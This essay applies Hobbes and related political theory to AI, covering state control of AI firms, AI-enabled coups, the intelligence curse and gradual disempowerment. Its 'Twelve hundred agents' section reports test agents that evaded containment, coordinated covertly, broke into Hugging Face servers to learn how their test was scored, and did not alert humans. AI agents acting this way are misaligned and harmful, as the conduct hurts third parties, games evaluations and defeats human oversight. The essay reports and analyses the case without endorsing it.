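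An AI soldier that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than a human one, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. The danger comes from systems that obey a particular person or follow every order from above, lawful or not. A government that demands models with no built-in refusals should therefore have to explain what will replace a human soldier's ability to refuse. In February 2026 the Pentagon had some good reasons for not wanting a private company to decide what its models would refuse, but those reasons did not explain what would replace that safeguard.

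The same argument gives little support for leaving AI companies alone, because secret loyalties are most likely to come from inside a company. Those loyalties could survive a state takeover, and absorption would also put the strongest models and the army under the same few people, making both of the other routes easier. A single national AI project would be especially risky because outsiders would have no comparable model to check or resist it with.

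No army had replaced its soldiers with AI by late 2026, and the scenarios assume systems much more capable than those armies were using. Automating enough of an army to matter may also take many years, giving legislators time to notice and object. But a coup does not require control of the whole army. Plotters need enough force to take a few key buildings and enough confusion to keep everyone else from intervening.

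Hobbes writes in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* that command of the militia, "without other institution, maketh him that hath it sovereign". By that test, a president who alone controlled an army of machines would be the real sovereign, whatever powers the constitution gave Congress and the courts. Hobbes would condemn a plot to seize such an army, but if it succeeded without a war and the public submitted, he would tell them to obey the new ruler. Liberals regard such a takeover as a disaster even when it is peaceful.

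### The state that made rights possible

Hammond does not think liberty grows as the state shrinks. He writes that he was an anarchist as a teenager and later "learned to love the state". In the second essay of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he argues that liberty in medieval Europe mostly meant a great lord's freedom to govern his own estate as he liked. Individual rights came later, with national governments strong enough to tax, keep records and apply the same law to everyone. A peasant could not enforce a right against his lord until some court had more power than the lord.

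He concludes from comparing Switzerland with Afghanistan that weakening a government is not the same as promoting liberty. Both countries have mountains and strong local loyalties. Swiss cantons govern much of their own affairs, but within a working legal order, and the country ranks near the top of most measures of freedom. The Afghan state was too weak to provide such an order, and the Taliban gained support by offering their own.

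This is a better argument for Hobbes's state than many of Hobbes's own, but it shows only that a strong state is necessary for rights. Stalin's and Mao's governments had more power to tax, record and command than any medieval king, and they used it to destroy individual rights. Hammond accepts that a strong state is not enough, since he borrows the idea of the corridor from Acemoglu and Robinson. His argument shows that a free country needs a government that can use AI well, but not that the government must be the only one with access to it.

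Hammond also expects the opposite danger, private power displacing the state, to arrive first. Constitutions restrain governments much more than they restrain companies. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would still protect Americans from having to incriminate themselves in court, but an employer could secretly use it on a recording of a job interview. In the third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond imagines a "techno-feudalism" in which a slow government loses one task after another to private providers, until neighbourhoods run their own camera networks and drones and people depend on landlords and companies for their safety.

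The dispute over Claude suggests that the state is not fading away, at least for now, since the government could threaten to cut a leading AI company off from its main suppliers. Private surveillance, such as a neighbourhood's cameras, may also strengthen the state, because the government can buy much of the data that companies collect.

Hammond is more convincing when he explains how AI-enabled attacks could lead to despotism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans accepted new surveillance powers and airport searches that most of them would have rejected a month earlier. He thinks the country overreacted, and he notes that officials kept and expanded the new powers long after the fear had faded. If a few people used AI to cause mass deaths, the public could react the same way on a larger scale, and frightened voters might give their government powers that no later election could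 take back. Liberals who fear a despotic Leviathan therefore have reason to want a government that can prevent such attacks.

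## Would a sovereign with AI still need its subjects?

Locke compared an absolute monarch to an owner who protects his working animals because he profits from them. He meant this as an insult, but Hobbes rested part of his case for absolute sovereignty on the same motive, since he thought a ruler had little to gain from harming the people who supplied his strength. A state that commands frontier AI is therefore more frightening if AI can replace its subjects' work than if the ruler still depends on them.

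### Why Hobbes expected rulers to behave

Hobbes puts the argument most plainly in chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, where he says that the good of the sovereign and the good of the people cannot be separated, and writes that "It is a weak sovereign that has weak subjects". In chapter 19 he uses the same idea to recommend monarchy. He assumes that rulers mostly put their own interests first when these conflict with the public's, so he wants a form of government in which the two seldom conflict. A king's riches, power and honour, he argues, come only from the riches, strength and reputation of his subjects, and he cannot be safe if they are too poor or divided to fight a war. But a corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from treachery or civil war than from public prosperity.

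Hobbes thought that a ruler who failed to see his own interest risked rebellion. Chapter 31 describes natural punishments, the harms that tend to follow bad conduct without a judge imposing them. Intemperance brings disease, cowardice brings oppression, and the "negligent government of princes" brings rebellion. Hobbes was not recommending rebellion, which he says brings slaughter, but he took the threat seriously. In chapter 30 he recalls how an outrage by a son of Tarquin, the last king of Rome, angered the Romans so much that they drove out Tarquin and ended the monarchy.

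Hobbes also thought rulers depend on what people believe. In *Behemoth* he writes that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". Threats cannot replace that belief, he argues in chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, because subjects who do not understand why they should obey will see punishment as a hostile act and resist as soon as they think they are strong enough. The sovereign therefore has to teach them the grounds of his authority. Hobbes expected this to be easy, because he thought the minds of common people were "like clean paper" unless the powerful or the learned had already scribbled on them.

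### Soldiers, taxpayers and officials

All of these arguments assume that a ruler needs people to work for him. Weak subjects make a weak sovereign because they are his soldiers and taxpayers. Rebellion hurts him because the rebels stop paying taxes and the troops he sends against them may change sides. Opinion matters because the people who carry out his orders could refuse. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made this last point in 1741, when he wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like beasts but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

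Technology has previously changed how many soldiers a ruler needs. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give an ancient example in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Military AI would concentrate power as bronze did if it depended on factories and data centres that only a few people controlled, but it might spread power if any town could build its own drones.

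Most governments still depend heavily on taxing people. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. If AI companies came to earn most of a country's income, its government could fund itself by taxing them instead of wages. AI could also do the work of officials, and a ruler who needed neither soldiers nor officials would not have to care whether they believed in him. One result is that a coup by AI becomes possible, but a ruler who came to power lawfully would gain the same freedom.

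A ruler who needs fewer people still depends on those who remain. If AI replaced nine soldiers in ten, the last tenth could still mutiny, and a thousand technicians who kept the drones flying might have more bargaining power than a hundred thousand conscripts did. Hobbes's argument would still give the ruler a reason to protect the technicians, but everyone else would lose much of that protection long before the ruler could do without people altogether.

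### Natural equality

The equality that Hobbes describes in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* leads people to fight, but it also gives them a reason to make peace on equal terms. In chapter 15 he says that even if nature had made people unequal, everyone must treat others as equals, because those who think themselves equal will accept peace only on equal terms. This is practical advice to the strong, who will have no peace until the weak agree to stop fighting.

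A ruler whose machines could detect plots and break up crowds would not need the agreement of his subjects. Hobbes comes close to admitting this when he says a man of irresistible power could have ruled without a covenant. If AI gave one person such power, none of Hobbes's reasons for treating others as equals would apply to that person.

In 1751, Hume took this thought further by imagining creatures living among us who were rational but too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, because justice exists between those who can be useful or dangerous to each other. He added that Europeans' great superiority had tempted them to abandon even humanity toward the people they conquered. Those conquests are better evidence of how rulers might treat people who cannot fight back than the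 imaginary creatures are.

Hobbes argued that even the weakest man can kill the strongest. That might still be true of a ruler armed with AI, who could still be poisoned or attacked in his sleep. The risk would restrain a ruler who worried mainly about his own life, but it would not make him depend on the public, because he could protect himself by trusting fewer people. Killing him might not help his subjects either, since his successor would inherit the machines.

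### The stationary bandit

In 1993 the American economist Mancur Olson modeled the common interest of ruler and people. He distinguished roving bandits, who take everything and move on, from a stationary bandit, who settles in one place and keeps the others out. Because the stationary bandit will collect again next year, he takes only a regular share, as a tax, and leaves enough to make work worthwhile. He may even pay for roads and courts, since he gets a share of whatever they add to the harvest. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also suppressed thieves and defeated a roving bandit known as White Wolf.

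Suppose such a ruler takes 40 per cent of everything his subjects produce. If he spends one unit of money on schools and this raises their output by 4 units, he gets back 1.6 and they keep 2.4. He will build the schools even if he doesn't care about his subjects. Now suppose AI does most of the valuable work, and the same spending raises what people produce by only 1 unit. He gets back 0.4, so he loses 0.6 by educating them.

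More generally, the ruler spends only when his share of the gain is greater than the cost. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, each unit he spends must raise output by more than 2.5 units (1 divided by 0.4). If it raised output by 2, the country would double its money, but the ruler would get back only 0.8 and would not build the schools. Hobbes's claim that a king's private interest is "the same with the public" was therefore too strong even without AI. Olson's ruler shares the public interest only in proportion to his taxes, and if he raises them too far, his subjects work less or hide what they produce.

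AI could also draw money away from people whose work is still valuable. Suppose each unit spent on data centres returned 3 and each unit spent on schools returned 1.6. A ruler who could afford only one project would choose the data centres. A ruler who could borrow cheaply would pay for both, so this problem depends on tight budgets. The fall from 4 to 1, however, would affect even a very rich state.

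Olson thought that a ruler who expects to lose power soon behaves like a roving bandit, because he will not be there to collect next year's taxes. His model implies that if AI made a ruler secure while his people's work was still valuable, he would have more reason to invest in them. But the same security would remove his fear of them, and fear is often a reason rulers spend money on people who bring in no revenue.

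### Gradual disempowerment

Olson's ruler decides for himself whether his people are worth the expense, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without anyone planning to take it. The paper argues that people keep governments and economies roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and they also have influence because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

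In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. People therefore do most of the work and choose most of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI took over the work, most income would no longer go to workers, who would have less to spend and less influence over what companies make. Strikes would lose their force, and an industry so harmful that decent people refused to work in it could easily use AI instead. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to make sure its citizens were represented.

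They think competition would push institutions in this direction even if many people disliked it. A company that insisted on human managers might lose to rivals whose AI decided faster. The winners could then use their wealth to lobby for laws that favoured further automation, making them richer still. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while directing less and less of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

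This is further from Hobbes than Olson's model is, because the ruler could lose power too. Hobbes assumed that some person or assembly would really make the final decisions. A president who accepted an AI's advice because it was nearly always right, and who could no longer follow its reasoning, would be sovereign in name only. Like everyone else, he would have given way because those who resisted fell behind.

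*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held so far. It is less certain that competition will always override people's other wishes. Countries keep juries, although professional judges would be quicker, and ban child labour, although some employers would find it cheap. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that voters and workers won such rules while they still had influence, and that people who had lost that influence might be unable to defend the rules. That seems right, but citizens could use the influence they have now to make laws that are hard to reverse.

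Not everyone who takes the danger seriously thinks it is likely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines how human-level AI might concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a "tail risk" and considers abundance and unprecedented freedom possible as well.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine are more pessimistic, and expect something close to the bad outcome by default. In their view, governments and companies look after people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaced human labour would weaken both reasons. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue, known as a rentier state, has less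 reason to educate people it does not need to tax.

Their best evidence is a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocrat in power from then on. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

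The comparison shows that resource wealth does not determine how a ruler treats his people. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s, so he had good reason to win his subjects' loyalty with clinics and schools. Hobbes would have recognised this as his natural punishment at work, or at least the fear of it. But Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would restrain a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot nearly every conspiracy and put down an uprising with cheap drones. They add that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them once the threat has passed.

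Their other examples are less convincing. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where about 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals. But untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and decades of war could explain much of the poverty. Norway is rich in oil and has an excellent government, which they attribute to the strong democracy it built before it found oil. Its state fund is worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so even heavy dependence on a resource need not ruin a country whose institutions are already good.

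Economists and political scientists also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Many studies compare countries by how much of their income comes from resources, but a badly governed country may depend on oil because its government has ruined every other industry. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on resources had not made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took the profits that foreign companies had kept.

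If Andersen and Ross are right, the resource curse falls on countries whose rulers collect the money, and absorption would let the rulers of an AI-rich state collect the profits from AI. That gives a Hobbesian a real reason to hesitate before nationalising AI companies. It is less of a reason to prefer subordination, because a government that left the companies private and taxed them heavily would also have an income that did not depend on its people. An autocrat who took half of a company's profits would need his other taxpayers just as little whether he took the money as tax or as dividends.

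AI differs from oil in ways that could make the curse stronger. Oil runs out, so a far-sighted ruler has a reason to prepare his people for other work. He also needs people to pump and guard it. Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving and eventually to replace those people too. They argue that an economy could continue even if nobody earned a wage to buy what the machines made, because rulers and rich owners would have large projects of their own, such as securing their position or colonising Mars, and businesses could trade land, energy and computing power with one another. Oil states have never had to run such an economy, so their history offers little evidence of how it would work.

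### Protection without obedience

Hobbes seems to leave a neglected people one remedy, which is to stop obeying. In chapter 21 he says subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign is able to protect them. That wording fits a king who has lost a war better than one who could protect his people and doesn't. But Hobbes also says that the purpose of obedience is protection, so a subject whom the state leaves to starve probably owes it no obedience. In the same chapter he says a man may disobey a command to go without food or medicine, and in chapter 27 he excuses anyone who steals food in a famine because he cannot get it by money or charity.

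Hobbes even allows some group resistance. People who have already rebelled or committed a capital crime, and who expect death for it, may join together to defend their lives. He says they were wrong to break the law, but that defending themselves afterwards is no new injustice unless they refuse a pardon. But this gives nobody a right to take up arms to save an innocent neighbour.

Suppose that a ruler's machines grow the country's food and guard the warehouses, and that he stops supplying a distant town. On Hobbes's principles, the townspeople have the right to break into a warehouse and defend themselves against the guards. But if they cannot beat the machines, that right will not get them food. They also cannot pressure the ruler by withholding taxes or refusing to serve in his army, because he needs neither from them.

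Being released from obedience might even leave subjects worse off. A subject can at least ask the ruler's judges to apply the ruler's laws, but Hobbes puts almost no legal limit on what a state may do to its enemies. The exchange of protection for obedience worked because each side needed what the other offered. In chapter 30 Hobbes calls taxes "the wages due to them that hold the public sword". People who could provide neither money nor service would receive protection only as a gift.

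### Value, votes and charity

Human work may keep its value for longer than these arguments suggest. Machines have taken over one task after another for more than a century, yet labour's share of American income is about the same. Even if AI became better than people at everything, there might not be enough computing power for it to do all the work, and people could still earn a living at whatever AI was least needed for. AI tools might also make educated workers more productive. If they raised the gain from a unit of spending on schools from 4 to 6, Olson's ruler would get back 2.4 instead of 1.6 and would build more schools.

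But work can have some value without paying enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after engines became cheap, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960, because a tractor did the work for less than the cost of feeding them. Unlike horses, people can vote and own shares, but those protections come from law, not from the value of their work. Drago and Laine similarly argue that parents may always want a human to teach their children, but that this gives a government no reason to pay for schools.

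Rulers also have motives other than revenue. Democracies already spend a great deal on retired people, who seldom fight or work, partly because pensioners vote and partly because most people think it would be wrong to abandon them. Hobbes thought the sovereign had a duty to provide more than bare survival. In chapter 30, he defines the safety of the people as including all the "contentments of life" that they can lawfully gain for themselves. He also says that the law should provide for anyone who cannot earn a living through unavoidable accident, while the able-bodied poor should be made to work and the state should encourage industries that employ them. He did not imagine that nearly everyone might be healthy and willing to work but unable to find work worth paying for, though his reasons for helping people disabled by accident seem to apply to them too.

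AI might also let a ruler support his people with a much smaller share of the country's output. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and its people live on 60 of them. If AI raised output to 1,000, the ruler could maintain their standard of living with 6 per cent of the total, so he would need to care about them only slightly to do it. This is perhaps the most reassuring reply to the intelligence curse, and it is also a reason to doubt that rich AI states would resemble poor oil states.

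A ruler's kindness does not restore what Hobbes had promised, because his ruler was supposed to look after his people out of self-interest, whether or not he was kind. Hobbes did not think the helpless should have to rely on private kindness, which he called "uncertain charity". A sovereign's charity is uncertain for the same reason if the people who receive it cannot insist on it. The desire for glory might help a little, since a ruler who wants admiration needs admirers. But Hobbes says in chapter 31 that people seek worship because those who see them worshipped think them powerful and are readier to obey them. A ruler who could get obedience from machines might no longer care much about admiration.

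### Companies that no longer need the public

AI could free a private company from the same kind of dependence. Employees are now one of the few internal checks on a technology company. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. They succeeded largely because Google would have struggled to replace them. A company whose AI did most of its engineering could ignore such a petition, and if it sold mainly to other companies and to governments, it would have little to fear from a public boycott.

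Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become "the new rentiers", collecting a share of the income from almost all economic activity, much as an oil state collects royalties. Leaving AI in private hands should therefore give liberals little reassurance. A chief executive who needed neither workers nor ordinary customers would have no more reason to look after them than Olson's ruler would have to look after his subjects once human labour lost its value.

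Such a company would still depend on a state's law and force to protect its property, unless it had its own army. Citizens could use their influence over the government to restrain the company if the state still needed them, but officials might put the company first if the state lived mainly on its taxes. If the state absorbed the company, the private owner would be gone, but officials would have the same income and even less reason to listen to taxpayers. But people who had lost their value as workers would still have votes in the state, which they never had in the company. Those votes give public control an advantage over private control, but only where those who command the machines still give up power when they lose an election.

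## Would owning the AI give the state command of it?

Voters can restrain whoever runs the AI only if the officials they elect control it. Absorbing an AI company would make the state the legal owner of the company's models and data centres. But the state's command of them would depend on whether the people who run the models, and the models themselves, follow the state's instructions.

Britain's takeover of the East India Company shows the difference between ownership and command. The company had a private army and collected taxes (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred its territory, powers and troops to the crown. The crown kept most of the company's officials, including the governor-general, Lord Canning, who became the first viceroy. It also let the company's directors choose seven of the fifteen members of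 the new council for India. Many of the company's European soldiers objected to being transferred without being asked, and about 10,000 took their discharge. The crown eventually gained command, but largely because it could train other people as administrators and soldiers.

### Ministers who know too much

Hobbes would call the head of a nationalised AI laboratory a public minister. In chapter 23 of *Leviathan*, he uses the term for anyone the sovereign employs in public business with authority to represent the state, including those who supply an army. Ministers may do nothing against the sovereign's command. Even a regent who governs a whole kingdom for an infant king doesn't become sovereign, because no commission transfers sovereignty "without express and perspicuous words". The state would therefore have the right to command the laboratory, but that right doesn't help a president if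 only the laboratory's director knows how to train the next model.

Hobbes faced a similar problem with popular generals such as Caesar. They worried him, but he says in chapter 30 that a commander needs his soldiers' love to do his job. His remedy is for the sovereign to be popular too, since soldiers rarely follow a captain against a ruler they love. That could work for an army, but a laboratory may depend on a few dozen people whose opinions differ greatly from the public's. The government could pay them to stay. Hobbes would not have objected to good wages for good work, but he warned against buying off ambitious subjects who threaten trouble, which he compared to Hercules fighting the Hydra, a monster that grew three heads for each one he cut off.

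The American state would start from a weak position. In Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell draws on work by the sociologist Marion Fourcade and her co-authors, who argue that governments once had more and better data than private companies and used it better, but that companies now have both the data and the best tools. Governments have also contracted out so much work that they struggle to carry out even basic functions alone. Some contractors know so much about a system they have built that officials can hardly replace them. Farrell concludes that the Trump administration's aim of privatising government conflicts with its aim of strengthening the president's authority, because a president who relies on contractors is vulnerable to their demands.

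His best example comes from the war in Ukraine, whose army relied on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites for communications. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, called Musk to ask for a few weeks to arrange a contract. According to his talking points, Kahl thanked Musk and acknowledged the costs he had borne, which is not how officials usually speak to suppliers.

Ownership would have spared Kahl that call, since the government could have kept the satellites on itself. But it would not have given his department engineers who could repair them. Absorption ends an owner's power to refuse, but the state remains just as dependent on the staff's knowledge. That dependence might shrink if the government trained its own experts, and a public laboratory would be a good place to do it.

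Singh and Reuel give a fuller account of how power moves between states and AI companies, in which each can strengthen or weaken the other. A state strengthens a company by providing chips or electricity and weakens it by restricting access to them. A company strengthens a state by supplying surveillance tools or military technology, and weakens it by keeping its models secret or threatening to move abroad. Singh and Reuel admit that they often cannot tell whether a company undermines a state deliberately.

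Most of these mechanisms could also operate inside a government, although the framework treats the company and the state as separate. A nationalised laboratory could not move abroad, but its director could still withhold technical details from a minister, as OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4 from the public. The government would probably also give the laboratory first claim on chips and power. The director might therefore have more resources than any private chief executive, as well as the state's authority. Under state ownership, the influence over models' behaviour that worried the D.C. Circuit would pass from the developer to whichever officials supervised the training.

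The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1952 it founded a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. Each laboratory has since reviewed the other's designs, so officials who could not judge a warhead themselves could at least ask a rival team to assess it. A government that merged every AI company into one national project would lose that advantage.

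### Advice that nobody can judge

Rulers also depend on advisers, and AI could become the most influential of them. In chapter 25 Hobbes separates counsel from command. Someone who commands gives no reason except their own will, while someone who counsels gives reasons drawn from the listener's good, so nobody can be obliged to follow counsel. If the listener promises to follow it, Hobbes says, it becomes a command. By that rule, a law that bound officials to accept a model's recommendations would make the model more than an adviser. An official who accepted every recommendation without promising to would still only be taking advice, though the results would be the same.

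Slomp, in *The Inconvenience of the Legislator's Two Persons*, argues that Hobbes relied on good counsellors to protect people from a ruler's mistakes. On this reading, a greedy or vain king governs badly only if he also misjudges his own interest, and advice can correct that. If Slomp is right, a Hobbesian has good reason to welcome an excellent AI adviser. Hobbes says that where a subject has infallible rules, as engineering has in geometry, no amount of experience can equal the advice of someone who knows the rules.

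Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor is that the counsellor's interests must not conflict with those of the person advised. With human advisers, he suggests looking out for men who live beyond their means and flatter the public's grievances. A model has no debts to reveal such a conflict, but its advice may reflect the wishes of whoever trained it, or a hidden loyalty that no test has found. Hobbes thought it harder still to tell which adviser knows most, because judging an expert takes much of the expert's knowledge. He relied instead on long practice and consistently good results. But a model could make thousands of excellent tax forecasts and still give terrible advice about a war, for which it had no record.

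Hobbes also wanted rulers to hear each adviser alone, so that one eloquent speaker could not sway the rest. A president could question several models separately, but copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement would add little to a single opinion.

### Bridges, madmen and idols

A human minister can at least answer for what he does. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes allows almost anything to have a representative, including a hospital or a bridge. But a bridge cannot authorise anybody, so its overseer gets his authority from the people who own or govern it. Children and madmen can have guardians, but they count as authors of a guardian's actions only if they later gain the use of reason and judge those actions reasonable. A heathen god could hold property through its priests, whose authority came from the state because "an idol is nothing".

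In all these examples a person acts for a thing. Hobbes did not discuss the reverse case, in which a thing, such as an AI agent, acts for people. His rules for human agents still work when the model does as it is told. If a ministry tells a model to order fuel and it does so, the ministry is the author of the contract. The difficulty comes if the model orders ten times too much. When a human clerk makes a bargain on authority he only pretends to have, Hobbes holds the clerk to it and not his employer. But a model has no money and has promised nothing, so nobody could be held to the contract. A legislature could fill this gap by making ministries liable for whatever their models do, as many countries make owners liable for their dogs. Such a law would settle who pays without making the model more likely to follow orders.

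Officials often blame a computer for decisions such as refusing a family's benefits. Hobbes's remark about idols helps rebut this excuse, because the official is like a priest who blames the god. Hobbes would trace the refusal to whoever gave the computer its authority.

### What would an AI agent fear?

Hobbes did not expect honour alone to make people keep their promises. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* he says that fear is the passion to rely on, and in the introduction he calls reward and punishment the nerves of the state, which move each of its joints to do its duty. An AI agent has joined no covenant. Hobbes thought covenants with animals were impossible because animals do not understand speech, but that reason does not apply to a machine that can discuss the terms of a contract. The difficulty is enforcing the machine's promise. A court can imprison a person who breaks a promise, but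 deleting a copy of a model may achieve nothing if thousands of identical copies are running, and nobody knows whether a model minds being deleted.

Developers do use what they call reward. They give a model many tasks, score the results, and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This resembles training a dog more than passing a law, because it changes what the model tends to do without threatening it. It can also go wrong by teaching the model to please whoever scores it, a fault Hobbes would have recognised in courtiers.

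If the state can rely on neither promises nor fear to control an agent, it has to use physical restraint, as Hobbes's conqueror does with a captive who has not yet submitted. For software, that means a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach.

### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and OpenAI gave them access to its offices for six days.

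OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be exploited in the permitted way, and agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents did so, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its servers.

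They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scoring system would check how those answers were found. It didn't, so they could have passed without attacking anybody.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned that its peers were "doing it" and concluded, "We should continue." At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked system. But a search of the records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

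Hobbes could classify this as a faction, since the agents had secretly joined their strength for a purpose nobody in authority had approved. But their behaviour fits his psychology much less well. In chapter 17 he argues that people, unlike bees and ants, need a ruler to live together because they compete for honour, think themselves wiser than those who govern, and use speech to mislead one another. The agents had speech, but they cooperated more like bees. They shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and invented vetoes and digital signatures with no sovereign to enforce them.

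Some agents even wrecked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Most of these believed they were going to fail anyway, so they gave up little, and one hesitated over wasting its remaining budget. Even so, the threat of being switched off seems unlikely to deter an agent that will switch itself off for the group. Actually switching agents off might still work, since the attack lost much of its force on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running for reasons the investigators could not establish.

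OpenAI owned the models and the computers the whole time. It had replaced the shared store on 6 July, after a security investigation, which erased an earlier message board. But agents were leaving messages in the new store within a day of the test's start. A government that had nationalised OpenAI in June would have owned the same agents.

A state laboratory might have contained the agents better, since it has no product to sell and could accept slower work. It might also have done worse, because secrecy could have kept outside investigators away. The incident does not show which is more likely. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. The agents were trying to pass an exam, not to take power. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether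 the agents would have done anything worse.

The investigators' difficulties may matter as much to a government as their findings. An official who spent ten seconds on each message would need 24 eight-hour days to read the board, and the records of the agents' reasoning were far longer. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They caught it making errors and interpreting what it read too charitably, and could not rule out that it had deceived them. Hobbes says in chapter 23 that nobody can be judge in his own cause. A minister who had to rely on one copy of a model to report on another would come close to breaking that rule.

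### Giving command away

A state could also hand over command willingly. The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people have already done something like this. He regards states and corporations as artificial agents, built to make decisions, borrow money and keep promises for longer than a human life. They consist of people, but can act in ways that none of those people would choose. Runciman takes seriously Hobbes's comparison of the state to an automaton, and calls the rise of modern states and companies a first "singularity", a term that usually refers to machines overtaking human intelligence. He is especially concerned about what states and corporations will do with AI.

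On this view, absorbing AI firms would pass AI from one artificial agent to another, and the public might not notice much difference. Runciman argued in 2000 that Hobbes's state is a person by fiction, like Hobbes's bridge, and does nothing until somebody acts for it. If so, saying that the state commands an AI is shorthand for saying that some official does.

But older artificial agents, such as the state, have a safeguard that AI lacks. Hobbes describes the state as an artificial man, with magistrates as its joints and counsellors as its memory. These are people, who can fear punishment, feel ashamed or resign. If software replaced them, the state would remain the same legal entity but lose most of the people who could refuse an order. Centuries of living with states are therefore only modest evidence that people can live safely with states run by AI.

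A government might hope to stay in command by letting AI carry out tasks but not govern, much as Hobbes's minister acts for a sovereign without becoming one. This works well for a driverless car, where the passenger chooses the destination and the government writes the traffic laws. It works less well when AI does many of the government's own tasks. If AI drafts the budget, selects officers, decides appeals over benefits and directs the defence of government networks, those tasks together include several of the powers that Hobbes thought made someone sovereign. A better test of whether the government is still in command is whether officials could dismiss the AI and still govern.

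Hobbes would have condemned an open handover, because he forbids a sovereign to give up any essential power. In chapter 21 he says that if a monarch renounces sovereignty for himself and his heirs, his subjects return to the state of nature. He also requires the sovereign to be a man or an assembly of men. A president who formally gave supreme authority to a machine would therefore be abdicating and leaving the office empty, however well the machine governed.

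A gradual handover is much harder for Hobbes to describe. The officials would never expressly transfer their authority, so by his rule about commissions they would still hold all of it. The handover need not involve bad counsel, since the AI's advice might be honest and usually right, or faction, since nobody need have conspired. Yet the officials might no longer be able to protect anyone without the AI, and Hobbes makes obedience depend on the ability to protect. The nearest case he discusses is the regent in chapter 23 of *Leviathan*. But a regency is meant to end when the infant king grows up, while officials who leave more decisions to an AI every year become less able to take them back.

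## Does rivalry between states strengthen the case for state control?

Governments may hand AI more work than they can supervise because they fear that a rival government will do so first. The same fear is behind the most common argument for a state AI project. Hobbes would have taken that argument seriously, because defence against foreigners is one of his sovereign's two purposes. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, people set up a common power to protect them from "the invasion of Forraigners, and the injuries of one another". In the earlier *De Cive*, he says that keeping peace at home is useless without the strength to resist outsiders.

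### Gladiators

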